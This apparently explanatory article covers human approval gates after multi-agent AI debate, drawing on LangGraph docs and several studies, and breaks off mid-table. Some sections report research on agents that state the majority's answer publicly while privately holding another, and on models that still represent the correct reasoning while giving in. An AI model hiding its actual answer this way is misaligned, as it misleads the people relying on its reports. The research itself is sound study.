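# Human approval gates after multi-agent debate: how people choose among competing AI-generated positions

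## What an approval gate is and when it can improve a decision

An approval gate is a point where an automated workflow stops until a person approves, rejects, edits or chooses. Developers place such gates in front of steps that are hard to undo, like a bank transfer or a change to a live database. In its simplest form the gate shows the person one proposal. A choice gate offers two or more competing positions, a position being an answer or recommendation together with the reasons an AI agent gives for it. (An agent, here, is a program that uses a language model to work through a task, often with tools such as a search engine or a command line.)

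Multi-agent debate is one way to produce competing positions. Several language-model agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and reply over one or more rounds. Researchers have mostly studied debate as a way for machines to reach a better answer on their own. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies collected up to July 2025. In 52.3% of the designs the agents settled the answer collectively, and in 39.1% a designated AI agent decided. Designs that leave the decision to a user are grouped with several unrelated designs in a miscellaneous category that makes up 4.6%. Human decisions are therefore rare in this literature, and the case for adding one depends on whether the person chooses better than a simple count of the agents' answers would.

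### One request, from question to resumption

Suppose an online shop runs its orders on an old database version that the vendor will stop supporting in six weeks. An engineer asks the workflow whether to migrate the database now.

Five agents receive the question and the same files, and each answers alone. For example, the prompts in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), a study of agents discussing survey questions, ask each agent for a choice and a written position, normally 100 to 200 words long, and state that no peer answers are available. Working alone first improved performance by up to 3.3% in *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025), where all agents drafted a solution before any contact, though the study used Llama 3 models that are now old. At the shop, three agents recommend migrating now and two recommend waiting.

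The agents then debate. In the protocol from *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), two rounds of debate follow the independent answers. In each round, every agent reads the others' previous answers, updates its own, and must state whether it changed position and why. Suppose that one of the shop's two cautious agents switches after reading about the vendor's migration tool. The other holds out because nobody has yet restored the latest backup on a test machine, so the debate ends four to one. This is a split case, meaning that the agents do not all hold the same position when the person decides. "Wait" is a minority position, meaning that fewer agents hold it than the leading one. Many debates leave no split. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a single round removed nearly all disagreement from a panel of seven AI judges.

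Now the workflow has to stop and wait for the engineer. LangChain, the company behind the widely used agent framework LangGraph, documents a function for this, named "interrupt", on its *Interrupts* page. When a step in the workflow, called a node, calls the function, LangGraph suspends the run, saves its state, and passes a message to the program that called the workflow. The message can be any plain data, such as text, numbers or lists, so a developer can send the engineer one proposed action or the two positions with all their reasons.

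A component called a "checkpointer" saves each snapshot under a thread ID, which works like a case number. According to LangChain's *StateSnapshot* reference, a snapshot contains the current values in the workflow, the name of the next node, the settings needed to find the snapshot and its predecessor, some metadata, a time stamp, the tasks due in that step and any unanswered interrupts. At the shop, the values would be the question, the first answers and the debate messages, if the developer's code put them there. If the code wrote only the leading answer into the state, the snapshot would still record the pause but would omit the argument about the backup.

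To resume, the program calls the workflow again with the same thread ID and the engineer's answer. A different ID would start an empty thread. The framework restarts the interrupted node from its first line, so any code before the pause runs again. If the debate and the pause are in the same node, the debate will run again after the engineer has answered. Language models do not reliably give the same answers twice, so the engineer's "option B" could then refer to a position that no longer exists. Putting the debate in an earlier node avoids this because its saved results stay the same.

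If nobody answers, LangGraph waits indefinitely, but in practice the pending question can be lost. LangChain's *Persistence* page warns that in-memory checkpointers lose everything when the process restarts, so a real gate needs to save its state in a database. On LangChain's hosted server, threads do not expire by default, but an operator can set a time limit. LangChain's *How to add TTLs to your application* gives an example that deletes the whole thread, including the pending question, after 30 days. Outside facts such as prices, stock or policy can also change during a long pause, so LangChain advises developers to re-read them before the workflow changes anything. For the shop, that would mean checking the size of the database and the state of the backup again.

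Other frameworks handle unanswered requests differently. AgentEnsemble's *Human-in-the-Loop Review* describes a Java framework whose gates time out after five minutes by default. The developer can have the workflow stop, fail with an error, or continue as if the person had approved. An ordinary gate stops by default, but the framework's browser dashboard continues by default. If a developer moves a gate from the terminal to the browser without changing the defaults, an unanswered request will therefore count as approval instead of stopping the workflow. AgentEnsemble also lets a gate wait indefinitely for someone with a particular role, such as a manager, which seems safer for a migration.

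### Yes-or-no gates, choice gates, votes and AI judges

With a yes-or-no gate, the engineer would see only "migrate now". LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* page lists four responses to a proposed tool call: approve it, edit its details, reject it with feedback, or reply directly when the agent has asked a question. The developer decides which responses each tool allows. In one example, the reviewer may approve or reject a database command but not edit it. An engineer who doubts the proposal at such a gate must work out alone what to do instead and why.

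A choice gate supplies the alternative. At the shop, the engineer could do any of the following:

- choose a position as it stands, for instance "wait";
- edit one, keeping "migrate now" but moving it to Sunday at 2 a.m.;
- combine the two: restore the backup on a test machine tonight, and migrate as soon as that works;
- send the question back, with a request that the agents check the backup tool's log for an earlier successful restore;
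- refuse all positions and leave the database alone, or ask the vendor.

LangGraph's interrupt function has no ready-made menu of this kind, but developers can build one. The engineer's answer can contain a choice or rewritten text. The workflow can send work back by branching from an earlier checkpoint. LangChain explains that every later step then runs again, including the model calls and the interrupt, so the engineer gets a new question at the end.

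Majority voting needs no person. A program takes the agents' most common final answer, regardless of their reasons. Motger and colleagues found this rule in 46.4% of the 97 designs that specified how to settle on an answer. Consensus rules are similar, but the agents keep talking until enough of them agree. Kaesberg and colleagues compared three consensus levels (more than 50%, more than 66%, everyone) with four kinds of vote. Voting did 13.2% better on reasoning tasks, and consensus did 2.8% better on knowledge tasks. When each agent could approve as many answers as it liked, the panel failed to settle on one in 59% of cases, mostly because the agents approved them all.

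The remaining arrangement is an AI judge. A judge is the person or model that decides which side of a debate is right, and an AI judge usually reads the whole debate first. Like the engineer at a choice gate, it can side with one agent against four. It can also make the same mistake as the four, since its training may have been similar.

### When a choice gate beats the majority

At the shop, following the majority means migrating now. The engineer can improve the decision only by rejecting that answer when another option is better.

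Consider only split cases. Let *a* be the share in which the majority is right and *b* the share in which a minority is right. In the rest, nobody is right. A workflow that always follows the majority is then right in a share *a* of split cases. The person can improve on this through a rescue, which means choosing a correct minority position over a wrong majority. Let *r* be the rate at which the person does so when a minority is right. The person can also do harm through a wrongful override, rejecting a correct majority position for a wrong one. Let *w* be the rate of that when the majority is right. The person keeps *a*(1 − *w*) of the correct majorities and gains *rb* from rescues:

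accuracy with the gate = *a*(1 − *w*) + *rb*

change against the majority = *rb* − *wa*

So the gate raises accuracy only if *w* is below *rb*/*a*.

In an invented set of 100 cases where the agents disagree, the majority is right in 70, a minority in 15 and nobody in 15. A person with a rescue rate of 60% recovers 9 of the 15 cases in which a minority is right. If the same person wrongly overrides 5% of the correct majorities, they lose 3.5 cases, and accuracy rises from 70% to 75.5%. If they wrongly override 20%, they lose 14 cases and accuracy falls to 65%. The gate breaks even at a wrongful override rate of 9/70, about 12.9%. A person who always chose the right position when there was one would reach 85%, because no position is right in the other 15 cases. They could exceed 85% only by editing or combining positions, or by answering independently.

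In this example, one more percentage point of wrongful overrides lowers accuracy by 0.7 points, while one more point of rescues raises it by 0.15. A person who departs from the majority equally often whether it is right or wrong lowers accuracy whenever *a* is larger than *b*. To improve accuracy here, the person must side with a correct minority more than 4.7 times as readily (70 divided by 15) as with a wrong minority against a correct majority.

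Two terms from research on AI advice apply here. Overreliance is following AI advice when it is wrong. At a yes-or-no gate, that means approving a bad proposal. At a choice gate, it can also mean choosing a wrong minority position because it is well written, since that position is AI advice too. Conformity pressure is the pull towards a view because several advisers share it, whatever their reasons. It lowers both the rescue rate and the wrongful override rate, and where majorities are usually right, the second effect can outweigh the first. Someone who always gives in to it makes the same decisions as majority voting but spends extra time reading.

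The classic argument for voting is the Condorcet jury theorem. It says that if each voter is more likely right than wrong, and the voters make errors independently, then a larger majority is more likely to be right. He et al. point out that language models break the second condition, since they learn from similar data and tend to make the same mistakes. Their experiment used an AI judge in place of a person. Three agents, running on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, debated 1,754 benchmark questions. After the debate, they split two to one on 686 questions (39.1%), and the single agent was right on 175 of those. GPT-4o then read each debate and could overturn the majority. It made 70 correct changes and 94 wrong ones.

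A second method did better with far fewer interventions. For this method, He and colleagues trained a small classifier, a statistical program, on 22 features of the debates, including how often agents changed position, how much endorsement each side received and whether the minority brought new arguments. The classifier made 39 correct changes and 9 wrong ones. The rates in the lower half of the table follow from these counts.

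| Who can overturn the majority | *a* | *b* | *r* | *w* | Break-even *w* | Change on split cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, few wrongful overrides (invented) | 70% | 15% | 60% | 5% | 12.9% | +5.5 points |
| Person, many wrongful overrides (invented) | 70% | 15% | 60% | 20% | 12.9% | −5.0 points |
| GPT-4o as judge, He and colleagues | 74.5% | 25.5% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 13.7% | −3.5 points |
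| Trained classifier, He and colleagues | 74.5% | 25.5% | 22.3% | 1.8% | 7.6% | +4.4 points |

GPT-4o recovered almost twice as many correct minority answers as the classifier but still did worse than no intervention. Over all 1,754 questions, including those where the agents agreed, the changes shrink to −1.37 points for GPT-4o and +1.71 points for the classifier.

These values need some care because the experiment counts all 511 remaining splits as cases where the majority was right, although in some of them all three agents may have been wrong. The classifier's result also depends on a separate cut-off for each of the six benchmarks, the smallest of which had only 33 split cases. With a single cut-off, the gain drops to 1.08 points. The agents were also small models, much weaker than current ones, so a stronger panel could split less often or in different ways. The ranking of the two methods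 is more informative than the exact margins. When majorities are right three times out of four, it is better to override them sparingly.

The formula leaves out the person's time and treats *r* and *w* as fixed, though both could worsen with approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as a person handles many requests. It also treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but migrating on a bad backup might lose a week of orders, while waiting unnecessarily might delay the shop by a few days. If *G* is the benefit of a rescue and *L* is the loss from a wrongful override, the condition becomes *rbG* > *waL*. An engineer may then be right to back a cautious minority that is usually wrong, even though doing so lowers the engineer's expected accuracy.

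The formula also does not cover disagreements about values. Someone can test whether the backup restores properly, but how much risk of a Saturday outage the shop should accept in return for an earlier finish is not a factual question. Two agents could agree on every probability and still recommend different dates. Neither position would be simply correct, so *a*, *b*, *r* and *w* would have no meaning. The engineer would then be deciding what the shop wants, and could learn very little about that from the number of agents on each side.

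## What happens to minority positions before the person sees them

A person at an approval gate can weigh only the dissent that reaches them. Before the debate at the online shop, two agents recommended delaying the migration, but only one still did when the engineer was asked to choose. If that agent had also switched, the engineer would have received a unanimous recommendation to migrate, perhaps with no mention of the untested backup.

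### Facts that disappear during a debate

In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a framework called DelibTrace to track what a debate loses. They used 710 moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum, on all of which human raters disagreed, and 1,044 news stories on contested public issues. Each case came with a yes-or-no question. GPT-5 split the background text into atomic facts, short statements each with one checkable piece of information. It merged overlapping facts, kept at most 15 per case, and marked as critical those that could change the answer. Human annotators agreed with these marks about 77% of the time, so which facts count as critical is partly a judgement call.

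GPT-5 then sorted the facts into four overlapping bundles. No bundle held every fact, but together they covered them all. Each agent received one bundle and an instruction to argue yes or no. It wrote an opening post containing all its facts, then discussed the question for three rounds. In some runs every agent read all the others' posts, while in others the agents formed a chain or a tree and read only their neighbours' posts. After each round, a language model checked which facts each post still contained and which side the post took.

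On the news stories, when all the agents read each other's posts, GPT-4.1 agents kept 65.9% of the critical facts after one round, 43.5% after two and 32.2% after three. A fact counted as kept if any agent still mentioned it. Gemini 3 agents ended with 64.8% and Qwen 3.5 agents with 71.5%. Wan and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 agents rewrite their posts three times without reading anyone else's. These agents lost only 19.2% of the critical facts, so most of the loss came from reading and answering the others.

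The prompt design probably contributed. After the opening post, an agent saw the question, its own last post and the posts it received from others, but not its original list of facts. Once a fact was missing from every post, no agent could bring it back. Agents also had to fit their updated view into one paragraph. A workflow that repeats the source files in every prompt might lose fewer facts. Wan and colleagues propose a shared record of the evidence as a remedy but did not test one.

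Their scores for individual agents look even worse, with falls of 60.5 to 84.8 points for critical facts, but these scores overstate forgetting. Each score is the number of facts in both the agent's bundle and its latest post, divided by the number in either, so an agent's score drops when its post includes a fact from a colleague.

The surviving facts were more general than the lost ones and often gave a distorted picture. GPT-5 judged that the facts at least one agent still mentioned, taken together, would support a misleading account of the issue in 58.4% of the news stories and 64.5% of the dilemmas. For the facts that all agents still mentioned, the rate was about 90% or higher. Wan and colleagues also tested clear-cut dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly from the full text. After a debate, the group answered 19.2% of them incorrectly, although this comparison does not separate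 the effect of the lost facts from other effects of the discussion.

The agents' stances converged at the same time. Wan and colleagues measured this with entropy, which (using base-2 logarithms) is 1 when the agents split evenly between yes and no, about 0.81 when they split three to one, and 0 when they all agree. For GPT-4.1, entropy fell from round to round. Telling the agents to be stubborn kept it much higher but hardly changed how many facts survived. The person at the gate could therefore see a dissenting vote without the best evidence for it.

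### Do agents really give up their positions?

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, groups of two or three agents debated 50 survey questions on political and social issues. Agents rarely ended with a different answer, choosing the same option at their first and last turns in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, depending on the group.

Instructing one agent to disagree made its partner much more critical but only slightly more likely to change its option. In 300 cases, one agent received a private instruction to oppose the conclusion of the message it was answering. Of the partner's replies, 76.0% leaned towards disagreement, against 25.7% in the ordinary debates. The partner changed its option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction.

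| | Wan and colleagues | *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Each agent has part of the facts | All agents have the same question and context |
| Starting position | The prompt assigns yes or no | Each agent chooses an option |
| Group size | Four | Two or three |
| Main measurements | Surviving facts and spread of stances | Change between first and last answers |
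| Result | Facts disappear and stances converge | Agents rarely change their option |

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the 92.2–96.6% range includes agents that agreed from the start and had no reason to change. Under neutral instructions, agents reported strong agreement with 64.7% to 92.4% of the messages they answered. The 92.2–96.6% range therefore does not measure how often minority positions survive.

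The starting positions also differ. DelibTrace assigned each agent a side, which might not be the one the model would have picked. When Wan and colleagues asked the same model the question directly, its answer matched the group's final majority in 59% to 76% of cases. Some of the convergence may therefore come from agents dropping their assigned side and returning to the model's usual answer. Agents in the survey debates started from their own choice, so they had no assigned side to drop.

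Distributed information is another plausible explanation. Another agent's message often contains new facts when each agent has different files, but rarely does when they all have the same ones. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* recommends giving agents different information for this reason, but leaves the test to later work. Neither study varied how facts were distributed while holding the starting positions fixed, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from sharing or splitting information. An experiment to settle this would run the same models on the same questions under four conditions, combining shared or split facts with chosen or assigned sides.

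The survey debates also show why an engineer should be careful about inferring conviction from a transcript, since a heated exchange may reflect little more than the developer's choice of prompt. Agents reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies when prompted to seek common ground, but in 9.5% to 19.3% when prompted to stress-test each position. Final answers still rarely changed.

### When agents withhold their dissent

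An agent's public answer can also differ from the one it gives in private. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, developed a mathematical model of when this stops a group from correcting itself. In the model, agents see only each other's public answers, and four behaviours determine what happens:

- **Withholding.** When the visible majority contradicts an agent's private answer, the agent states the majority's answer with probability *c*.
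- **Internalisation.** An agent that has withheld its answer adopts the majority's answer privately as well, with probability *a*.
- **Reconsideration.** An agent that states its own answer may reconsider it. The probability is *ρ* if everyone it sees disagrees, and proportionally lower if only some do.
- **Correction.** An agent that reconsiders ends up with the right answer with probability *r*.

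Suppose nearly every agent is wrong and only a few are right. Reconsideration moves agents towards the right answer at a rate of *ρr* and away from it at *ρ*(1 − *r*). The net correction rate is the difference:

*γ* = *ρr* − *ρ*(1 − *r*) = *ρ*(2*r* − 1)

Only stated dissent can prompt others to reconsider, so the correct minority gains at a rate of (1 − *c*)*γ*. It loses members at a rate of *ca*, when agents withhold the right answer and then adopt the wrong one. The minority grows if the gain is larger than the loss, which happens when *c* is below a threshold:

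*c*\* = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*)

Mansuri and colleagues illustrate the model with *a* = 0.5, *ρ* = 1 and *r* = 0.8. Then *γ* is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the threshold is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. If agents withhold dissent 30% of the time, the gain is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and the loss is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the correct minority grows. At 70%, the gain is 0.18 and the loss is 0.35, so the minority dies out. Stronger internalisation makes recovery harder, and raising *a* to 0.9 lowers the threshold to 0.40. If *r* is 0.5 or lower, this mechanism cannot help the group recover even when every agent speaks openly, because reconsidering is no better than chance.

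The formula assumes a large group, two possible answers and that each agent can see at least three colleagues. Mansuri and colleagues tested its predictions on real models with a hidden-profile task, in which a group can find the right answer only by pooling what its members know. Five agents had to choose the better of two job candidates. A shared briefing listed three positive findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. A typical agent's private notes added one for the weaker and two for the stronger, so that agent saw the weaker candidate ahead by 4 to 3. If all five held notes like these, the pooled findings would favour the stronger candidate by 11 to 8. In each of three rounds, every agent announced a recommendation and could disclose one private finding. The researchers also asked each agent for its own answer in a separate request and told it that nobody on the panel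 would see the reply.

Across nine models, discussion improved accuracy less when the estimated withholding rate was higher relative to the group's threshold. Two of three further benchmarks showed the same pattern, but the relation was unclear on the third, MuSiQue. Agents withheld least when told to answer honestly even if everyone else disagreed, and most when told that the team valued agreement.

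A follow-up experiment on four models suggests that withholding plays a causal role. When the researchers replaced every public answer with the visible majority's answer, the benefit of discussion almost vanished. Replacing public answers with private ones helped only GPT-4o mini, because the other three already gave the same answer in public and in private.

Six models gained less from discussion when reasoning was switched on (or, for one of them, increased) because they were more likely to adopt the majority's answer privately and less likely to correct errors. Reasoning models also tended to share evidence for their own answer and leave out contrary evidence. GPT-4o mini more often shared enough evidence to settle the question than the reasoning models did, but used it less well.

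The measure of "withholding" is too broad because it counts every agent that publicly moves to the majority after privately opposing it, including agents persuaded by new evidence. In most rounds where reasoning models made this switch, both the disclosed evidence and the agent's new private answer favoured the majority. The mathematical model also underestimates how often groups recover from a wrong majority, because it doesn't account for hidden facts being revealed. This is a reason for approval gates to preserve evidence as well as votes.

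### What a model still computes after giving in

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) examined the internal states of four open-weight models, whose inner workings researchers can inspect. Each question had an unstated intermediate step, which they call the bridge. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model must get from the church to Spain, the bridge, and then to Madrid. An agent first answered correctly on its own, then answered again after three scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Nobody in the conversation named the bridge.

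The researchers applied the Jacobian lens, a method that translates activity in a model's middle layers into words the model is poised to produce, at the start of the second answer. They checked whether the bridge was among the top 100 entries in a vocabulary of at least 128,000, then subtracted the result for an unrelated place. A score of 0 means the bridge showed up no more often than the unrelated place. The scores below are for agents that gave in, with their first answer either visible in the conversation or hidden from them.

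| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Bridge score | Gave in, first answer hidden | Bridge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, then, agents often still represented "Spain" while answering "Rome". With the first answer hidden, all four did.

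A model can work out from the question itself that the bridge is Spain, whatever it is about to answer, so finding the bridge inside these agents doesn't show that they still believed the answer was Madrid. Agents that had never answered before also represented the bridge when they went along with the others. A model can also have "Spain" available without endorsing "Madrid". When Ni and Zou artificially strengthened the bridge inside the two Qwen models, the original answer became the most likely one in 41% and 19% of cases, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated bridge. The same intervention had essentially no effect in Gemma and Llama.

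A low score is just as hard to interpret. When a coordinator dictated the answer, the bridge almost disappeared from three of the models, although they still had everything they needed to work it out. Ni and Zou also let copies of each model debate freely and compared their stated votes with votes inferred from their internal states. In the first round after the initial answers, the stated votes were at least as accurate as the inferred ones for every model. Reading internal states is therefore not yet a way to tell which agent is right.

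The large jump for Qwen3.5-4B, from 8% to 89%, suggests that seeing its own earlier answer had anchored the model. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* reports a similar effect in Qwen3.8-27B, whose probability for its chosen option averaged 45.9% before it had stated an answer and 93.0% afterwards. But Llama gave in less often when its first answer was hidden, so anchoring does not work the same way in every model. The number of dissenters left at the end of a debate can depend heavily on what the developer keeps in the prompt.

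### Detecting a correct minority from the debate record

Minority Sentinel, a classifier from He and colleagues, uses 22 features of a debate. Ten describe the agents' conduct and four describe the pattern of votes. For the remaining eight, GPT-4o grades the quality of both sides' arguments without access to the correct answer. The classifier combines many small decision trees to estimate the probability that the minority is right, and the program overturns the majority when that probability exceeds a cut-off. He and colleagues chose each cut-off to keep at least 95% of the correct majorities in place.

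The classifier made 39 correct overturns and nine false ones, raising overall accuracy from 74.3% to about 76.0%. A perfect selector would have reached 84.3%.

Results varied widely by subject. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the classifier recovered 11 of 16 correct minorities with no false overturns. He and colleagues attribute this to clear signals, such as a dissenter pointing out an arithmetic error. On CommonsenseQA, where several answers can seem plausible, it recovered only 3 of 54 and made two false overturns. The minority's chance of being right in a split case ranged from 14.0% on one benchmark to 47.0% on another, so a person shouldn't assume that dissenters are right equally often on different types of question.

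The most informative features measured how much support each side's reasoning received. If the minority's arguments earned nearly as many endorsements as the majority's, the majority was less reliable. Using only the ten conduct features, the classifier still overturned the majority correctly 31 times and wrongly nine times. However, a dissenter's persistence can mislead. In six of the full system's nine false overturns, the dissenter was the GPT-4o mini agent, which was prompted to act as a rigorous auditor and resist conformity. Its persistence may have reflected that prompt as much as the evidence.

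A workflow could use such a score to flag which splits a person should review. He et al. tested it only as an automatic rule, so it is unknown whether seeing the score would help people choose better.

### Panels with several model families

Developers often mix models from different companies, hoping the models will make different mistakes. Whether the evidence suggests that this protects minority positions depends on what is being compared.

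In Wan and colleagues' tests on news stories, the choice of model mattered more for preserving critical facts than variety did. A mixed team of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the facts, compared with 35.7% for a team of three GPT versions, 64.8% for an all-Gemini team and 71.5% for an all-Qwen team. The GPT team included the old GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4.1 agents lost many facts even among themselves. When every agent read all the others, the three single-model teams averaged 56.2%, so the mixed team did only slightly better than the average of its parts.

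In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, mixing model families affected what agents said much more than what they chose. Under the stress-test instruction, 43.7% of replies in mixed pairs leaned towards disagreement, compared with 12.0% in same-model pairs. But mixed pairs changed their option on only 4.8% of turns, and same-model pairs on 4.1%. A mixed panel may therefore give the person more objections to read without its agents changing their choices much more often.

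He and colleagues also used models from several vendors, but they ran no single-vendor panel for comparison and gave each agent a different role, so their results cannot show what the mix of vendors contributed. Mansuri and colleagues studied only groups in which every agent used the same model, so their threshold might differ in a mixed panel, where some agents could withhold dissent far more than others.

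### What to save before and during the debate

The most useful precaution is to record every agent's answer before it sees anyone else's. At the shop, the engineer would then see that the panel began at three to two and ended at four to one, along with the reason the fourth agent gave for switching. The saved state should include the final answers too, because a debate can correct mistakes.

The difference can be large. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the five agents is right 70% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that "migrate" and "wait" start out equally likely. A four-to-one vote then makes the majority answer about 93% likely to be right:

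(0.7/0.3)³ ≈ 12.7, and 12.7/13.7 ≈ 93%

A three-to-two vote makes the majority position only 70% likely to be right. If the fourth agent switched only because the others were ahead, its vote adds no evidence, and an engineer who reads the final count as four independent votes against one will be far too confident. If it switched because of the vendor's migration tool, the engineer can check that tool. Even the original three votes are weaker evidence than the calculation assumes, because the agents' errors are unlikely to be independent.

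The facts behind each answer should also be recorded outside the debate. A workflow can save each agent's evidence with its source before the first exchange, add new facts as they come up, and leave the list intact when an agent changes sides. The engineer would then still see "nobody has restored the latest backup on a test machine", even if no agent mentioned it in the last round. Agents could read the same list in every round, which would address the problem of DelibTrace agents losing track of their original facts. However, more complete lists take longer to read, and none of these experiments measured how much of such a record a person would use.

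A claim that is preserved for the person to see may still be false. Wan and colleagues placed one agent with false information among GPT-4.1 agents with accurate but partial facts, and 58.9% of the final outputs contained the falsehood. Links to the source files would let the engineer check both the dissenter's claim about the backup and the majority's claim about the migration tool.

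## Three ways to show disagreement to the person who decides

A workflow can save every agent's first answer and evidence, but the engineer at the online shop still needs to read them before choosing between the majority's advice to migrate now and the minority's advice to test the backup first.

The engineer could see this disagreement in three very different forms. A decision packet contains a recommendation with the dissent attached. Microsoft's Model Council produces two full reports and a summary of their differences. The Habermas Machine, which mediates between people, produces a single statement that both sides might accept. The versions below, written for the shop, are invented.

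### A recommendation with the dissent attached

Prakash (2026), in *From Debate to Deliberation*, describes Deliberative Collective Intelligence (DCI), a procedure in which four agents with different roles discuss a problem. The Framer defines the problem, the Explorer looks for unusual options, the Challenger looks for weaknesses, and the Integrator combines the results. A session has five phases:

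1. **Arrival.** The agents settle what the question is and what it leaves out.
2. **Independent first thought.** Each agent gives its view before reading the others'.
3. **Mutual engagement.** The agents question, criticise and extend each other's ideas.
4. **Collective shaping.** They identify the main disagreements and two to four possible courses of action.
5. **Closure.** They record a result, the remaining doubts and the next steps.

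Every contribution must carry one of 14 labels. Agents can define the problem (frame, clarify, reframe), add ideas (propose, extend), test them (ask, challenge), combine them (bridge, synthesize), cite evidence or change their minds (ground, update), and suggest a decision (recommend). With the last two labels, they can open a separate session on part of the problem (spawn) and bring back its result (recall). If a contribution has the wrong format, the software rejects it and prompts the agent again. At the shop, the point about the backup would be a "challenge" aimed at "migrate now", so a program could find it without interpreting the whole conversation.

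DCI also chooses an option. It groups the proposals into at most five options, which the agents criticise and revise, and keeps up to three finalists. Each agent then scores the finalists on every criterion, and the program adds up the scores:

total for an option = Σ over criteria *w* × (Σ over agents *s* × *k* × *e* × *f*)

Here *w* is the weight of the criterion, *s* the agent's score, *k* its confidence, *e* the strength of its evidence, and *f* how well its role fits the criterion. The agents supply *k* and *e* themselves, which can change the result. Take two agents and one criterion, with *w* and *f* both equal to 1:

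| | Score for waiting | Score for migrating | *k* × *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | 8 | 4 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
| Explorer | 5 | 7 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Plain total | 13 | 11 | |
| Weighted total | 6.45 | 6.87 | |

Waiting has the higher unweighted score, but migrating has the higher weighted score because the Explorer is more confident. An engineer who saw only the selected option would not know that the weighting changed the result.

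The session ends if one option leads by a set margin, has enough support, or faces no objection serious enough to block it. Otherwise the agents go back to criticising the options. If they still haven't settled after the last round, a series of fallback rules picks a winner. The engineer might then receive this packet:

- **Selected option:** Migrate on Sunday at 2 a.m. with the vendor's tool, because support ends in six weeks.
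- **Residual objections:** Nobody has restored the latest backup on a test machine.
- **Minority report:** Wait for a successful test restore. If the migration fails and the backup is unusable, the shop could lose a week of orders. Confidence: 0.6.
- **Next actions:** Reserve the maintenance window and tell the warehouse.
- **Reopen if:** A test restore fails, or the vendor extends support.

The condition for reopening is useful only if somebody runs the test, but the next actions don't include it. Reviewers should check that each condition in a packet has an owner and a date, and that the test will happen before the step that is hard to undo.

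The wording of the minority report also matters. In a worked example from Prakash, four agents designing a system that must process 100,000 events a second choose a conventional design over a database whose entries nobody can alter. The minority report describes the rejected option as "conceptually superior for auditability but impractical within constraints". The words "impractical within constraints" are the majority's objection. An engineer would get a fairer account if the dissenting agent wrote its own entry.

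### How well the packets performed

Prakash tested DCI on 45 tasks, including software design, policy questions, risk analysis and five routine problems where it was not expected to help. All the agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off, and a newer Gemini model graded the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which system had produced them. The comparison systems were:

- a single agent;
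- four agents answering separately, with an AI judge picking the best answer ("voting");
- one model producing several lines of reasoning, from which the system selects the best answer ("self-consistency");
- four agents debating without phases or labels.

| System | All 45 tasks | Hidden-profile tasks (5) | Routine tasks (5) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 8.84 | 9.25 | 7.88 | 3,809 |
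| Voting | 8.78 | 9.30 | 8.86 | 31,987 |
| Self-consistency | 8.65 | 9.08 | 8.96 | 21,249 |
| DCI | 8.24 | 9.56 | 5.39 | 237,565 |
| Unstructured debate | 7.75 | 9.03 | 8.58 | 9,458 |

DCI scored 0.60 points lower than a single agent and used about 62 times as many tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes and that vendors usually charge for. Its best results came on hidden-profile tasks, where the answer depends on combining scattered information, but it beat the single agent there by only 0.31 points.

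DCI scored 0.49 points higher than unstructured debate across all tasks, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 1.12). Without the routine tasks, the advantage was 0.95 points (0.41 to 1.54). Structure therefore seems to help when several agents discuss a difficult problem, but these results give little reason to hold such a discussion if the only aim is a better answer.

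It is also unclear which parts of the structure help. Average scores were slightly higher each time Prakash removed the roles, the labels or the procedure for reaching a decision. None of the differences was statistically significant, and each comparison used 25 tasks without the feature and all 45 tasks with it.

The strongest argument for DCI is the packet. Every session produced one, and 98% of packets included a minority report, while none of the other systems' answers did. However, Prakash doesn't mention telling the other systems to write one. A single agent told to add the best case against its own recommendation would compete with DCI and use much less compute. Even without such an instruction, the single agent's answers listed more risks than DCI's (10.5 on average, against 4.3) and more objections (7.3 against 3.8), though these counts don't measure whether the points were good.

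Minority reports appeared in 98% of cases (44 of the 45 tasks), so at least four of the five routine problems had one. Prakash observed that the agents invented disagreements on these problems. When a report appears almost every time, the engineer cannot use it to tell which decisions need extra care, and people may learn to skip it. How the session ended could be more informative. In 51% of sessions, the agents did not converge and the fallback rules chose the option. DCI's output includes a field for this, which an approval gate should display next to the recommendation.

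No people read the packets in this evaluation, so it did not measure rates of rescue or wrongful override. Prakash also warns that agents without the necessary knowledge can agree on a wrong answer, and that the formal procedure may make people trust that answer more than they should.

### A matrix without a recommendation

Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, built a system for residents who are weighing up plans for a local data centre. It combines a map, public records and residents' testimony with two AI agents, an Environmental Advocate and a Corporate Executive. Both receive the same evidence, and the second agent replies to the first. A further call to a language model then summarises the exchange in a "deliberation matrix" with five fields. For the shop, it could look like this:

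| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Core issue | Whether to migrate before anyone has tested the backup |
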